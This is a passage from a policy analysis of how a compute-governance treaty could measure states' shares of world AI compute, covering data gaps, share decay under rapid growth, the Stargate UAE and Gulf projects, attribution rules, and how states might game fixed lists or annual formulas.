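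The agreement offers limited reassurance because the demand estimate depends heavily on the proportion of China's chips assumed to be in operation at any moment. By that estimate, China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents in operation, and dividing by an assumed 20% gives a total of about 2.8 million. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. The first article expresses confidence only that the total is right within an order of magnitude.

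### How wrong a 1% or a 10% share could be

A state's share can be wrong because either the world total or the state's own total is wrong. Errors in the world total usually matter less. For example, the uncertainty about Amazon's chips is about plus or minus 330,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5% of the world total of 22 million. If a state with none of those chips had a 10% share, this uncertainty would move its share to between 9.85% and 10.15%.

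Errors in a state's own total can be much larger. Estimates of the chips smuggled into China give a rough guide. With the median estimate, China had about 1.86 million H100-equivalents. Its total is 20% lower with the low estimate and 50% higher with the high one. If the data for a state with a reported share of 10% were equally poor, its true share could be anywhere from 8% to 15%.

A country with a 1% share would have about 220,000 H100-equivalents, and one company could account for half of them. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips had left a country with a reported share of 1%, the country's true share would be 0.5%. If researchers had instead missed one site in that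 country with 100,000 H100-equivalents, its true share would be almost 1.5%.

These are rough estimates, and they assume that the parties have already agreed on a unit and an attribution rule. For a $100 million budget split by compute share, the 10% holder's correct bill could be from $8 million to $15 million, and the 1% holder's from $0.5 million to $1.5 million. The parties might accept that uncertainty in their bills, but they would find it harder to accept a 1% threshold for inspections, because the data could not show whether a small holder was above or below it.

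### What reports and inspections would add

To calculate shares by location, an agency would need every state to report, on the same date, the number and model of the chips at each large site and whether they were in operation. The owner and user rules would also require the names of the companies that own the chips and those that rent them.

Many governments would have to collect this information from scratch. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament in December 2026 that "we do not even know who is importing these chips". Companies need no licence to import AI chips into Malaysia, but since July 2025 they have needed a permit to send American ones out. The minister asked the United States for a list of buyers. According to The Vanguard USA, he has also said that data centres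 will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

National reports would let an agency compare the number of chips that states declared with the number that manufacturers had sold. If manufacturers had delivered 22 million H100-equivalents and states declared 20 million, the agency would know that about 2 million were missing, broken or not yet installed, but not where they were.

Serial numbers could help to find chips that have been moved to another country. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia that it had legally supplied in late 2025. Gigabyte could do this only after someone had found the rack. If states had to report serial numbers, an agency could notice when a chip disappeared from one country's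 register or turned up in another's.

Inspectors could then check whether the declared chips were there, as Nvidia did at Megaspeed's sites. They would not need to visit every site. Suppose a 1% holder declares 220,000 H100-equivalents at 40 sites, with 80% of them at the ten largest. If inspectors found all the declared chips at those ten, but a quarter of the chips at the other thirty were missing, the state's total would be too high by only 11,000, and its true share would be 0.95%. Inspectors who visited only declared sites would still miss a data centre that a state had hidden, but the gap between sales and declarations would limit how many chips it could contain.

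## How quickly a compute share goes out of date

The Annex I countries' share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions took 33 years to halve. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured in October 2026, a state that bought no more AI chips would lose half its share of world compute in about nine months. The largest holders have all kept buying, so their shares have changed more slowly, but still several times faster than emission shares.

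### The arithmetic

Suppose that a state's compute grows by a factor a each year and the world's by a factor b. If the state starts with the share s₀, its share after t years is:

sₜ = s₀ × (a ÷ b)^t

The number of years it takes to reach a threshold T is:

t = ln(T ÷ s₀) ÷ ln(a ÷ b)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a equals b, the state's share stays the same however many chips it buys.

Epoch AI found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so b is about 2.5. A state that adds nothing (a = 1) keeps 40% of its share each year, so its share halves in ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.4) = 0.76 years. If it started with 10% of the world's compute, it would have 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. A state whose compute grows fivefold each year doubles its share annually, so it would go from 0.5% to 2% in ln(4) ÷ ln(2) = 2 years.

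| Yearly growth of the state's compute | A 1% share after one year | After three years | Time to halve or double |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40% | 0.06% | Halves in 9 months |
| 1.5-fold | 0.60% | 0.22% | Halves in 16 months |
| 2-fold | 0.80% | 0.51% | Halves in 3.1 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.00% | 1.00% | No change |
| 3-fold | 1.20% | 1.73% | Doubles in 3.8 years |
| 5-fold | 2.00% | 8.00% | Doubles in 1 year |

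Even a government that doubled its country's compute every year would see its share shrink by a fifth each year.

The formula assumes smooth growth, but a small holder's compute grows in steps. At the end of 2025, when the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents, a state with 50,000 of them had a share of 0.2%. One new site with 200,000 would have raised that to 1.1%.

For a very large holder, b depends heavily on the holder's own growth. If the United States has 72% of the world's compute and triples it in a year while everyone else's grows by half, world compute grows 2.58-fold and the American share rises to 84%. A holder with a 1% share that grew at the same rate as the United States in this example, while everyone else's compute grew by half, would almost double its share. Small holders are therefore much more likely than the United States to cross a threshold.

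### From chips sold to chips in existence

Epoch's 2.5-fold figure is for sales, but a state's share depends on the total stock of chips. Once sales have grown steadily for several years, the stock grows at the same rate. At 2.5-fold growth, each year's sales make up 60% of all the compute sold up to that point, so the total also grows 2.5-fold.

When sales growth slows, the growth of the stock takes a few years to adjust. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales had grown sixfold every year through 2023 and 2.5-fold every year since, the stock would have grown 3.1-fold in 2024, 2.7-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026. The last figure matches the growth in capacity that Epoch AI reported in November 2026. Both of Epoch AI's figures rely on its sales data, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence that the data are accurate. In January,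 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* had estimated that capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year.

Scrapped chips make little difference to these rates. If every chip lasted exactly four years, the retired ones would account for less than 3% of all compute ever sold. Delays between sale and installation matter more. A delay that is the same everywhere lowers the world total but doesn't change the total's growth rate or any country's share. If one country waits longer for electricity than others, its share of working chips falls below its share of purchases.

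World growth may also slow further. Epoch sees some evidence of this, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Europe 2031, which measures compute by its power use, projects that annual growth will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031 because of bottlenecks in chip production. A state that added no compute would then take about three years to lose half its share. Frequent recalculation is therefore most useful while the industry is growing as fast as it is now.

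### Why an absolute threshold ages differently

If a treaty sets its threshold in H100-equivalents instead of a percentage, the time a state takes to reach it doesn't depend on how fast compute grows in the rest of the world. A state with c H100-equivalents, whose compute grows by a factor of a each year, reaches a threshold of T in ln(T ÷ c) ÷ ln(a) years. Any state whose compute keeps growing will eventually reach the threshold.

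At the end of 2025, 1% of the world's compute was about 220,000 H100-equivalents. A state with a tenth of that, growing by half each year, would reach 220,000 and enter the heavy tier in 5.7 years. If the world's compute continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, the state's share would by then have fallen from 0.1% to less than 0.006%.

Shares cannot produce this crowding, because they always add up to 100%. At most ten states can hold 10% each, and if the United States has 72%, at most 28 others can hold 1% each. To keep an absolute threshold equal to 1% of world compute, the parties would have to raise it from 220,000 to 550,000 after one year and to almost 1.4 million after two. But a threshold for dangerous training runs should stay fixed, because the absolute number of chips matters there.

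### A test on the years since 2019

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated national shares from a database of large AI computing clusters. The United States had about 70% of the total at the start of 2019 and around 75% in March 2025. China's share rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to around 15% by March 2025. In the formula, a ÷ b for China was about 1.26 in the first three years and 0.73 afterwards. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the Chinese peak was real or came from gaps in their data.

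Testing a list of every state with a compute share above 1% would require a yearly total for each state. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) adds up Epoch's cluster data month by month from January 2020, but only for the United States, China, the European Union and the rest of the world. These totals allow a coarser test, with a 10% threshold and the EU counted as one party. The test uses December 2024 in place of January 2025 because the series has no Chinese figures for the first half of 2025.

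| Date | United States | China | EU | Rest of the world | Parties above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 39.7% | 40.4% | 3.6% | 16.4% | United States, China |
| January 2021 | 40.0% | 34.5% | 10.4% | 15.1% | United States, China, EU |
| January 2022 | 37.9% | 36.7% | 8.5% | 16.9% | United States, China |
| January 2023 | 49.8% | 29.4% | 10.3% | 10.6% | United States, China, EU |
| January 2024 | 64.1% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 13.2% | United States, China |
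| December 2024 | 61.8% | 23.5% | 3.4% | 11.3% | United States, China |
| July 2025 | 68.6% | 17.6% | 4.1% | 9.7% | United States, China |

The next table compares each January's list with the lists one, three and five years later. The last column shows what part of a budget would fall on the wrong group if the four groups split it by their shares in the first year.

| Age of the list | Lists compared | Entries | Exits | Lists out of date | Average part of the budget misallocated |
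|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10% |
| Three years | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 22% |
| Five years | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22% |

The European Union accounts for every entry and exit. It was only just above 10% in January 2021, by about 150 H100-equivalents, and in January 2023, by about 500. If the treaty had let parties leave only after falling below 8%, the EU would have entered in 2021 and left in 2024, making two changes instead of four.

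A January 2020 list of the largest compute holders, naming only the United States and China, would still have been correct in July 2025. But if the budget had been divided using the 2020 percentages, at the end of 2024 China would have been paying 40% of it with 23% of the compute, and the United States 40% with 62%. On this evidence, a fixed list can identify the very largest holders for years, but fixed percentages are a poor way to divide costs among them.

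The test cannot show how quickly a list with a 1% threshold would have gone out of date. Based on the totals for July 2025, at most 13 states besides the United States and China could have been above 1%. Epoch AI noted that Germany, Japan and France, traditional leaders in high-performance computing, had only marginal roles in AI clusters by May 2025, so a 1% list from 2019 would probably have lost some members. A single state counted under "rest of the world" could also have briefly passed 10% before 2025 without being visible in the data.

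Even the figures for the largest holders are uncertain, because the database covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis alone accounts for almost a tenth of the July 2025 total. China's share rose from 16% to 23% between February and March 2024, so its bill could change by almost half depending on the measuring date. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the public version rounds the specifications of Chinese systems to one significant figure, and Epoch has deprecated the dataset. The two analyses are also hard to reconcile for the early years. Pilz and colleagues put the American share at about 70% at the start of 2019, but the Federal Reserve's totals give 40% a year later.

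Epoch's newer data come from chip sales and customs records, so they can't be added to the older series without adjustment. China had 17.6% of the cluster total in July 2025, but about 5.5% of world compute at the end of that year by Epoch's count of legal imports and domestic production. An agency that changed sources between those dates would have reported that China's share fell by more than two-thirds in five months.

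The customs data that Banyan Hill reports show how a country's share of new chips changes its share of the total stock. Suppose that the United States had 62% of the stock at the end of 2024, about the same as its share of new chips until then. It received 72% of new compute in 2025, so if the stock grew 2.5-fold that year, its share at the end of the year would be 0.4 × 62% + 0.6 × 72%, or 68%. Adding the first half of 2026, when it received 78%, would bring its share to about 72%, which agrees with Epoch's figure for all deliveries since 2022. Its share of the stock would then have risen by about 10 points, while its share of new chips rose by 16.

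### What late data and averages do

If an agency uses data that are d years old, the share it calculates for a state is the state's current share multiplied by (b ÷ a)^d, where a is the yearly growth factor of the state's compute and b is that of total compute. For example, if total compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, year-old data will give a state whose compute grew fivefold half its real share, and a state that added no compute 2.5 times its real share.

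An averaging window causes a similar error, and its size depends on the order of the calculation. The agency can average a state's compute over three years and divide by the world's average, as the UN does with income, or it can calculate a share for each year and average the three shares. The table assumes annual readings and steady growth throughout the window. Each cell gives the agency's figure as a multiple of the state's current share, followed by the resulting delay in crossing a threshold.

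| Method | State growing fivefold a year | State adding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Data one year old | 0.50; enters 12 months late | 2.5; leaves 12 months late |
| Three-year average of compute, current data | 0.79; 4 months late | 1.9; 9 months late |
| Three-year average of shares, current data | 0.58; 9 months late | 3.3; 15 months late |
| Average of compute, data one year old | 0.40; 16 months late | 4.8; 21 months late |
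| Average of shares, data one year old | 0.29; 21 months late | 8.1; 27 months late |

Averaging compute over three years and then calculating shares gives a less outdated result than averaging the three yearly shares. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the latest year makes up 64% of the three-year world total, so it counts most. Averaging the shares gives each year equal weight, including years when the industry was much smaller.

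If heavy duties begin at 2%, the state that grows from 0.5% to 2% in two years would enter the tier late. With averaged shares and year-old data, it would enter after three years and nine months, when it already held 6.9% of the world's compute. If the agency averaged compute instead of shares, the state would enter five months earlier, with 5%. The delay would be much longer under a treaty that copied the UN's timetable. The newest figures are five years old by the last year of a UN scale, so a state whose compute share had doubled every year since then would be assessed as if it had one thirty-second of its current share.

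An agency could not reliably make up for the delay by projecting shares forward from announced plans. In the Federal Reserve's totals of existing and planned clusters, which leave out China, the share of the rest of the world (everywhere but the United States and the EU) rises from 10% at the end of 2025 to 43% at the end of 2030. One planned campus in Abu Dhabi accounts for about three-fifths of the rest of the world's 2030 capacity. Almost half of the American figure for 2030 appears to be a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch rates as unlikely. Europe 2031, which includes China and measures power, forecasts a share of only about 11% for the rest of the world by the end of the decade.

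Old data distorts emission shares much less than compute shares. The Annex I countries' emission share fell by about 2% a year between 1990 and 2023, so data one year old would have overstated it by about 2%, and a three-year average of such data by about 4%. China's share of the cluster total fell about seven times as fast between January 2020 and July 2025, a rate that halves a share roughly every four and a half years. A state that bought no chips would lose as large a fraction of its compute share in one month as the Annex I countries lost of their emission share in three and a half years.

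## What the two rules would have said about the Gulf states and the Stargate projects

Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi, could by itself decide whether the United Arab Emirates has heavy duties under a compute treaty. Its first phase would hold slightly more than 1% of the world's AI compute as of the end of 2025. But it was not due to open until December 2026, when it would probably hold less than 0.5% of the world total. Lists drawn up in 2022 or January 2025 would probably have left the Emirates out. An absolute threshold could cover them as soon as the first phase opened, while a recalculated share might cover them a year later and then stop covering them.

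### What exists and what is only planned

Stargate is a project by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank to build AI data centres, mostly in the United States. Stargate UAE is its first site abroad. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps other states build AI infrastructure.

An October 2026 opinion article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, warns that people often confuse Stargate UAE with the larger campus planned around it. The U.S. and UAE governments announced the campus during President Trump's visit in May 2025. It would have 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, which is the first gigawatt,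 and the rest of the campus is still only planned.

Saudi Arabia's effort runs through Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. This was the position of both states in early December 2026:

| Project | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| G42's chip approval | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | Approved in November 2025 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 megawatts (MW) | Due in 2026; opening unconfirmed |
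| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | Under construction; Epoch AI expects it in January 2028 |
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW, including Stargate UAE | Planned, possibly across several sites |
| Humain's chip approval | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | Approved in November 2025 |
| Humain's project with Nvidia | 84 MW | Planned |
| Humain's overall target | More than 6 GW by 2034 | Target only |

Neither G42 nor OpenAI appears to have announced that the first 200 MW are running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its data-centre directory updated on 23 November 2026, lists the site's current compute as zero. But the entry's newest satellite image is from November 2025, when two buildings were partly finished, so the zero isn't based on a recent observation. Epoch AI predicted that both buildings would open on 1 December 2026, partly by comparing them with a similar data centre in the emirate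 of Ajman that was more than a year behind schedule.

Other reports are only slightly more informative. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first phase as almost finished and quotes an unnamed executive who said that work had never stopped. In late October, The National wrote that it was unclear how far construction had progressed. Without a report from the operator or an inspection, an agency calculating compute shares in December 2026 could have justified entering either zero or 253,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch's estimate for the first phase.

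The chip approvals cover fewer chips than the buildings need, so they do not settle the matter. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that 1 GW takes about 500,000 chips. The first 200 MW would therefore need about 100,000, almost three times the number approved for G42 in November 2025. Epoch AI mentions reported agreements that would let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 chips a year, and since July 2026 Oracle has been able to send chips to the Emirates without a licence.

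In May 2025 SiliconANGLE, citing Reuters, gave the same figure of 100,000 chips for the whole data centre, which it described as a 1 GW facility. The Middle East Institute estimates that this many chips would fill only the first phase. On that estimate, a statistician who used the figure for the whole site would understate the completed site's chips by a factor of five.

Most of the known figures for Saudi Arabia are permissions and targets. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* reports that Humain announced the 84 MW project in October 2026. At the Middle East Institute's ratio, the project would need about 42,000 chips. Humain's target for 2034 is more than seventy times the size of this project.

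Both states started from a small base. EnterpriseAM, a regional business publication, cites industry data that put the whole Middle East at roughly 1 GW of data centres of all kinds, with 2.2 GW under construction and another 12 GW planned. The National's October article reports that data centres in the Emirates used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 340 MW. If all of that had powered AI chips, it would have been about 1.1% of the world's AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026. Capacity is always higher than average use, but much of that electricity must have gone to ordinary computing, so the Emirates' share of AI compute was probably below 1%.

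### War, dispersal and a threatened tax

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Six months later, according to EnterpriseAM, Amazon said it could not restore access to data that customers had stored only in one of its Emirati zones. In April, Iran's armed forces also named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that showed its location, close to an air base that hosts American troops.

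Emirati officials then began to reconsider the 5 GW campus. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from September, cites four people who expected a network of data centres across the country instead of one site. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The first phase would continue with some extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned but that the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan.

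Dispersal would not change the Emirates' share if compute is counted by location, because all the sites would still be in the Emirates. Inspections would become harder, though, because inspectors would have to visit many more buildings and the government might hesitate to let foreigners into an underground site that holds military data. The chips might also be less useful for training, because large training runs work best when the chips are close together. A count in H100-equivalents would not reflect that loss.

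A war could also leave a country with fewer working chips than were delivered to it. If an attack disabled a data centre, an annual count of working chips would show the loss the following year. With a three-year average, the state's payments would still partly reflect the lost chips for another two years. A fixed list would not reflect the loss until the parties amended it.

Other problems have slowed construction. In May 2026 Paul Bloch, whose company DDN sells data storage to G42, told Semafor that suitable buildings, power and expertise were scarce, as well as chips, and that large data centres cost at least twice as much as five months earlier. A G42 executive told Semafor that the war was deterring skilled workers from moving to the Emirates.

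The newest threat to these plans came on 20 November 2026, when Trump said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he named a project in Finland that he would not allow, but did not say how the tax would work or when it would start. Both that article and AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* report him saying that he had not yet told his own officials about it. The tax was therefore a threat rather than a policy, and it might not apply to Stargate UAE, because an Emirati company probably owns the chips there.

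If the tax did stop a project in the Gulf, world compute might barely change. Europe 2031 argues that chipmakers are already producing almost as many chips as they can, so a chip one country does not receive goes to another. If the Emirates lost Stargate UAE to Texas, the American share would rise by about as much as the Emirati share fell.

### A large project but a small share

Europe 2031 estimates that the world had about 30 GW of AI data centres at the start of 2026. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW would be 0.7% of that. The chips in that first 200 MW would be 1.15% of the world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at that time. With a threshold of 1%, the Emirates would have had light duties if the treaty measured power and heavy duties if it measured chip speed.

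Most of the gap comes from the efficiency of new chips. The first phase would have about 1,270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the world average was about 730, because the world's stock included older Nvidia chips and less efficient Chinese ones. Some of the gap may also come from Epoch AI's 200 MW covering only the computing equipment, while the world figure may include cooling and lighting. At a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI estimated that 1.4 GW of computing equipment would need about 2 GW in total. At that ratio, Stargate UAE's first phase would need about 290 MW, just under 1% of the world total.

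Both percentages also compare a data centre due in December 2026 with a world total from eleven months earlier. The next table uses totals for matching dates where possible. It assumes that the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its AI power 2.2-fold, which Europe 2031 gives as the current rate.

| Emirati compute | World total used | Share by power | Share in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
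| G42's 35,000 approved chips: 70 MW, or 87,500 H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Stargate UAE, first phase: 200 MW, or 253,000 | End of 2025 | 0.7% | 1.15% |
| The same | End of 2026 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Stargate UAE, complete: 1 GW, or 2.02 million | End of 2027 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| The whole campus: 5 GW | 2031 | 1.4% | Depends on the age of its chips |

Stargate UAE's compute would grow eightfold in thirteen months, but the Emirates' share of world compute would only about triple, to 1.5%. If the country then added nothing during 2028 while the rest of the world kept growing at the same rate, its share would fall to 0.6% by the end of that year. A gigawatt-scale data centre would therefore not keep a state above a 1% threshold for long unless the state kept adding compute.

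The 1.5% figure is uncertain because it combines separate forecasts. Epoch AI assumes that the later buildings will hold much more efficient chips than the first two, while the world total extends recent growth in chip sales. If those better chips made the world's compute triple each year instead, the Emirates' share at the end of 2027 would be 1.0%, at the threshold.

Europe 2031 forecasts a world total of about 370 GW in 2031, and the 5 GW campus would be 1.4% of that. Its share in H100-equivalents would be the same only if its chips were as efficient as the world average. If the campus were filled with chips early and the world average became 50% more efficient than those chips, its share would be 0.9%. New chips raise a state's share in the year it installs them, but the advantage disappears as other countries install newer ones.

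Humain's target of 6 GW by 2034 is too distant for a firm answer. Six gigawatts would be 1.6% of the 2031 total, but if the world's AI power grew by a quarter each year after 2031, the total would be about 720 GW in 2034, and Humain would have 0.8% of it.

### Whose compute is it?

Counting by location would assign all of Stargate UAE to the Emirates. Counting by owner would probably do the same, because Epoch AI thinks G42 is likely to own the chips. Counting by user would assign the site to the United States, because OpenAI uses it. Baxtel's directory page *OpenAI* lists OpenAI and Oracle as the operators, with the site leased from G42's cloud business.

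G42 and its cloud business, Core42, may become American companies to keep their licence-free access to chips after April 2027. EnterpriseAM notes that the American export rule does not define what becoming American involves. It might require a new headquarters, an American parent company or different shareholders. June Park, a political economist whom it interviewed, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status rather than restructure the companies. If they did become American, the owner rule would count all their chips in the United States' total, even if none of the chips moved.

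Core42 also has data centres in the United States. It is expanding a site in New York state from 18 MW to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis. If it owns the chips there and they are as efficient as those at Stargate UAE, the completed sites will have about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The Emirates' share could then vary as follows, with the first phase of Stargate UAE open and a world total of 55 million:

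| Rule | Emirati compute, in H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 253,000 | 0.5% |
| Owner, with G42 still Emirati | About 354,000 | 0.6% |
| Owner, with G42 and Core42 American | None of these chips | 0% |
| User, with OpenAI as the user | None of Stargate UAE; Core42's customers would decide the rest | Close to 0% |

Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished site could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the Emirates to the most advanced AI models. If the user rule counted those customers instead of OpenAI, much of the compute would again be classed as Emirati.

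Counting by location could also become harder. Since the Iranian attacks, Emirati officials have been prominent in discussions about "digital embassies", small data centres that one state runs under its own laws on another's territory. EnterpriseAM gives the example of Estonia, which has kept copies of government databases in Luxembourg since 2019, at a site that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonia's approval. No Gulf state has such a site yet, and a small one would hardly affect any state's share. But if states built larger ones, the location rule would make the host responsible for chips it could not inspect.

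### The American sites

Stargate's American sites are much larger. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes seven, with more than 9 GW planned in total. In April 2026 only the Abilene, Texas, site was running, with about 0.6 GW and 500,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.2 GW by September. The others were under construction, and most were due to be finished at the end of 2028. In a September update, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still listed the New Mexico site as under construction but projected 5.1 million H100-equivalents there, up from 4.6 million in April.

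| Sites | Planned H100-equivalents | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Shackelford County, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan | About 15.8 million | United States | United States (Oracle) | United States (OpenAI) |
| Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio | Up to 2.8 million | United States | Japan (SoftBank) | United States (OpenAI) |
| Stargate UAE | About 2.0 million | Emirates | Emirates (G42, probably) | United States (OpenAI) |

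None of this could change the American tier. Suppose the world had 344 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, after three more years of 2.5-fold growth, and the United States had 72% of them. The seven sites would hold about 5.4% of the world total. If all those chips went to other countries instead, the United States would still have 66.6%. Its proportional share of a $100 million budget would fall from $72 million to $66.6 million, but its inspections would not change.

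In April 2026 the half-finished site in Abilene already had about 1.7% of the world's compute. The same site in a country with no other AI chips would have been enough to put that country under heavy duties at a 1% threshold.

If a treaty counted chips by the nationality of the owner's parent company, SoftBank's two sites in Texas and Ohio would add as much as 0.8 percentage points to Japan's share at the end of 2028. If world compute only doubled in each of 2027 and 2028, they would add as much as 1.3 points, which would be enough on its own to put Japan in the heavy tier.

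### Other countries that might host Stargate

In 2025, OpenAI announced plans for Stargate projects in Norway (230 MW), the United Kingdom (up to 31,000 chips) and Argentina (up to 500 MW). These were initial plans and do not show that any chips are running. Plans can change even after construction begins. OpenAI intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft became the partner for the adjacent 900 MW site.

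If Norway's 230 MW project were as efficient as the first phase of Stargate UAE, it would have about 290,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the world total at the end of 2026. The British chips would make up about 0.1% if they were GB300s. Neither project alone could take its host country past 1%, though the country's other chips might.

By 2031, the outcome could depend on projects by many companies. Europe 2031 lists announcements of 5 GW in India and 4 GW in South Korea, which would be 1.4% and 1.1% of its world total. It forecasts that Norway will have about 9% of Europe's 21 GW, or 0.5% of the world's, and lists the United Kingdom among countries with a planned site of more than 500 MW. Argentina's 500 MW would be 0.1%. India and South Korea are the most likely of these hosts to pass a 1% threshold, but South Korea would fall below it if more than about a tenth of its planned capacity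 never opened.

### Which tier each rule would give

The final comparison uses a 1% threshold and counts compute by location. The absolute threshold is 220,000 H100-equivalents, which was 1% of the world total at the end of 2025. The Emirati figures count only Stargate UAE and follow Epoch AI's schedule. The Saudi figures count Humain's 35,000 approved chips and its 84 MW project as if both were complete, for a total of about 194,000 H100-equivalents. Both states have other chips, so their true shares would be somewhat higher.

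The earlier lists require more guesswork because there are no reliable chip counts for the Gulf states. In January 2025 the world had about 8 million H100-equivalents, so a state needed about 80,000 to reach 1%. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia probably had fewer, because exporting advanced American chips there had required a licence since October 2023. The evidence for 2022 is weaker still, but neither state would likely have been on a list of large holders.

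| Rule | United States | Emirates, end of 2026 | Emirates, end of 2027 | Saudi Arabia, both dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List drawn up in 2022 | Heavy | Probably light | Probably light | Probably light |
| List drawn up in January 2025 | Heavy | Probably light | Probably light | Probably light |
| List drawn up in December 2026 | Heavy | Light | Light | Light |
| Annual share | Heavy | Light (0.5%) | Heavy (1.5%) | Light (0.4% or less) |
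| Three-year average of compute | Heavy | Light (0.3%) | Heavy (1.1%) | Light |
| Three-year average of shares | Heavy | Light (0.2%) | Light (0.6%) | Light |
| Absolute threshold | Heavy | Heavy if the first phase is running | Heavy | Light (194,000) |

If negotiators had considered plans as well as working chips, the 5 GW campus would have been a good reason to put the Emirates on the December 2026 list. But the list would then have imposed heavy duties on the country years before most of the chips arrived, and some might never arrive.

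Under the annual share, a short construction delay could decide the Emirates' tier. Stargate UAE's 2.02 million H100-equivalents would fall below 1% of the world total about five months into 2028, when that total passed 202 million. If the full gigawatt opened later than that, the site alone would never put the Emirates over the threshold. If it opened on time, the Emirates would have heavy duties after the count at the end of 2027, but would return to the light tier after the next count unless they added more compute.

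Under the absolute threshold, the Emirates would stay in the heavy tier. Saudi Arabia would be close to joining them, needing only about 10,000 more GB300s to reach 220,000 H100-equivalents. If the parties divided a $100 million budget by compute share, the Emirates would owe about $0.5 million at the end of 2026, $1.5 million at the end of 2027 and $0.6 million at the end of 2028.

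## How states could exploit a list or a formula

A government that knows the rule can change what it builds, when it installs the chips and what it reports. The calculations for the Gulf states leave this out, because they assume that governments would build the same data centres whatever duties followed. A government has the most to gain from such changes before it signs if the treaty uses a fixed list, but it has something to gain before every count if the treaty uses a recalculated share.

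### Bargaining over the names

A place on a list can last for decades, so governments have good reason to fight over it. If heavy duties cost a state $10 million a year more than light ones, staying off a list that lasts twenty years saves it $200 million, while staying under the threshold in an annual recalculation saves it $10 million for that year.

A government can also delay new data centres to stay off a list. If negotiators announce in 2027 that they will base the list on each state's compute at the end of 2028, a state near the likely threshold can wait until January 2029 to open a data centre. Negotiators can prevent this by choosing a date that has already passed, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but then they have to use older data.

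Once the treaty is in force, a state in the light tier has little reason to leave that tier. Suppose the three states in the earlier example had divided a $100 million annual budget by their compute shares at signature and frozen the result. State C would still pay $8 million a year after its compute had grown tenfold, instead of $46.5 million. Blocking an amendment would save C $38.5 million a year, the same amount that A and B together would overpay. They could offer C money to accept new shares, but an offer large enough to persuade C would use up everything they stood to gain. They would need to offer something else that C wanted, such as access to chips.

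A state outside the heavy tier can also add as many chips as it likes without increasing its duties. If the treaty counts compute by location, the list gives companies from heavy-tier states a reason to build there too, which helps make the list outdated. American export controls may have had a similar effect in Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy at home.

### The ratchet effect

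Annual recalculation removes most of these incentives but creates another, which economists call the ratchet effect. In the classic case, Soviet planning, a factory that met or exceeded its target received a higher one in later years, which gave its manager less reason to try hard (Bhaskar, *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*). *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models this as a choice over many periods, in which the enterprise weighs a larger reward for good results now against more ambitious targets later. A state under a compute formula weighs whatever it gains from its chips against a larger duty the next year.

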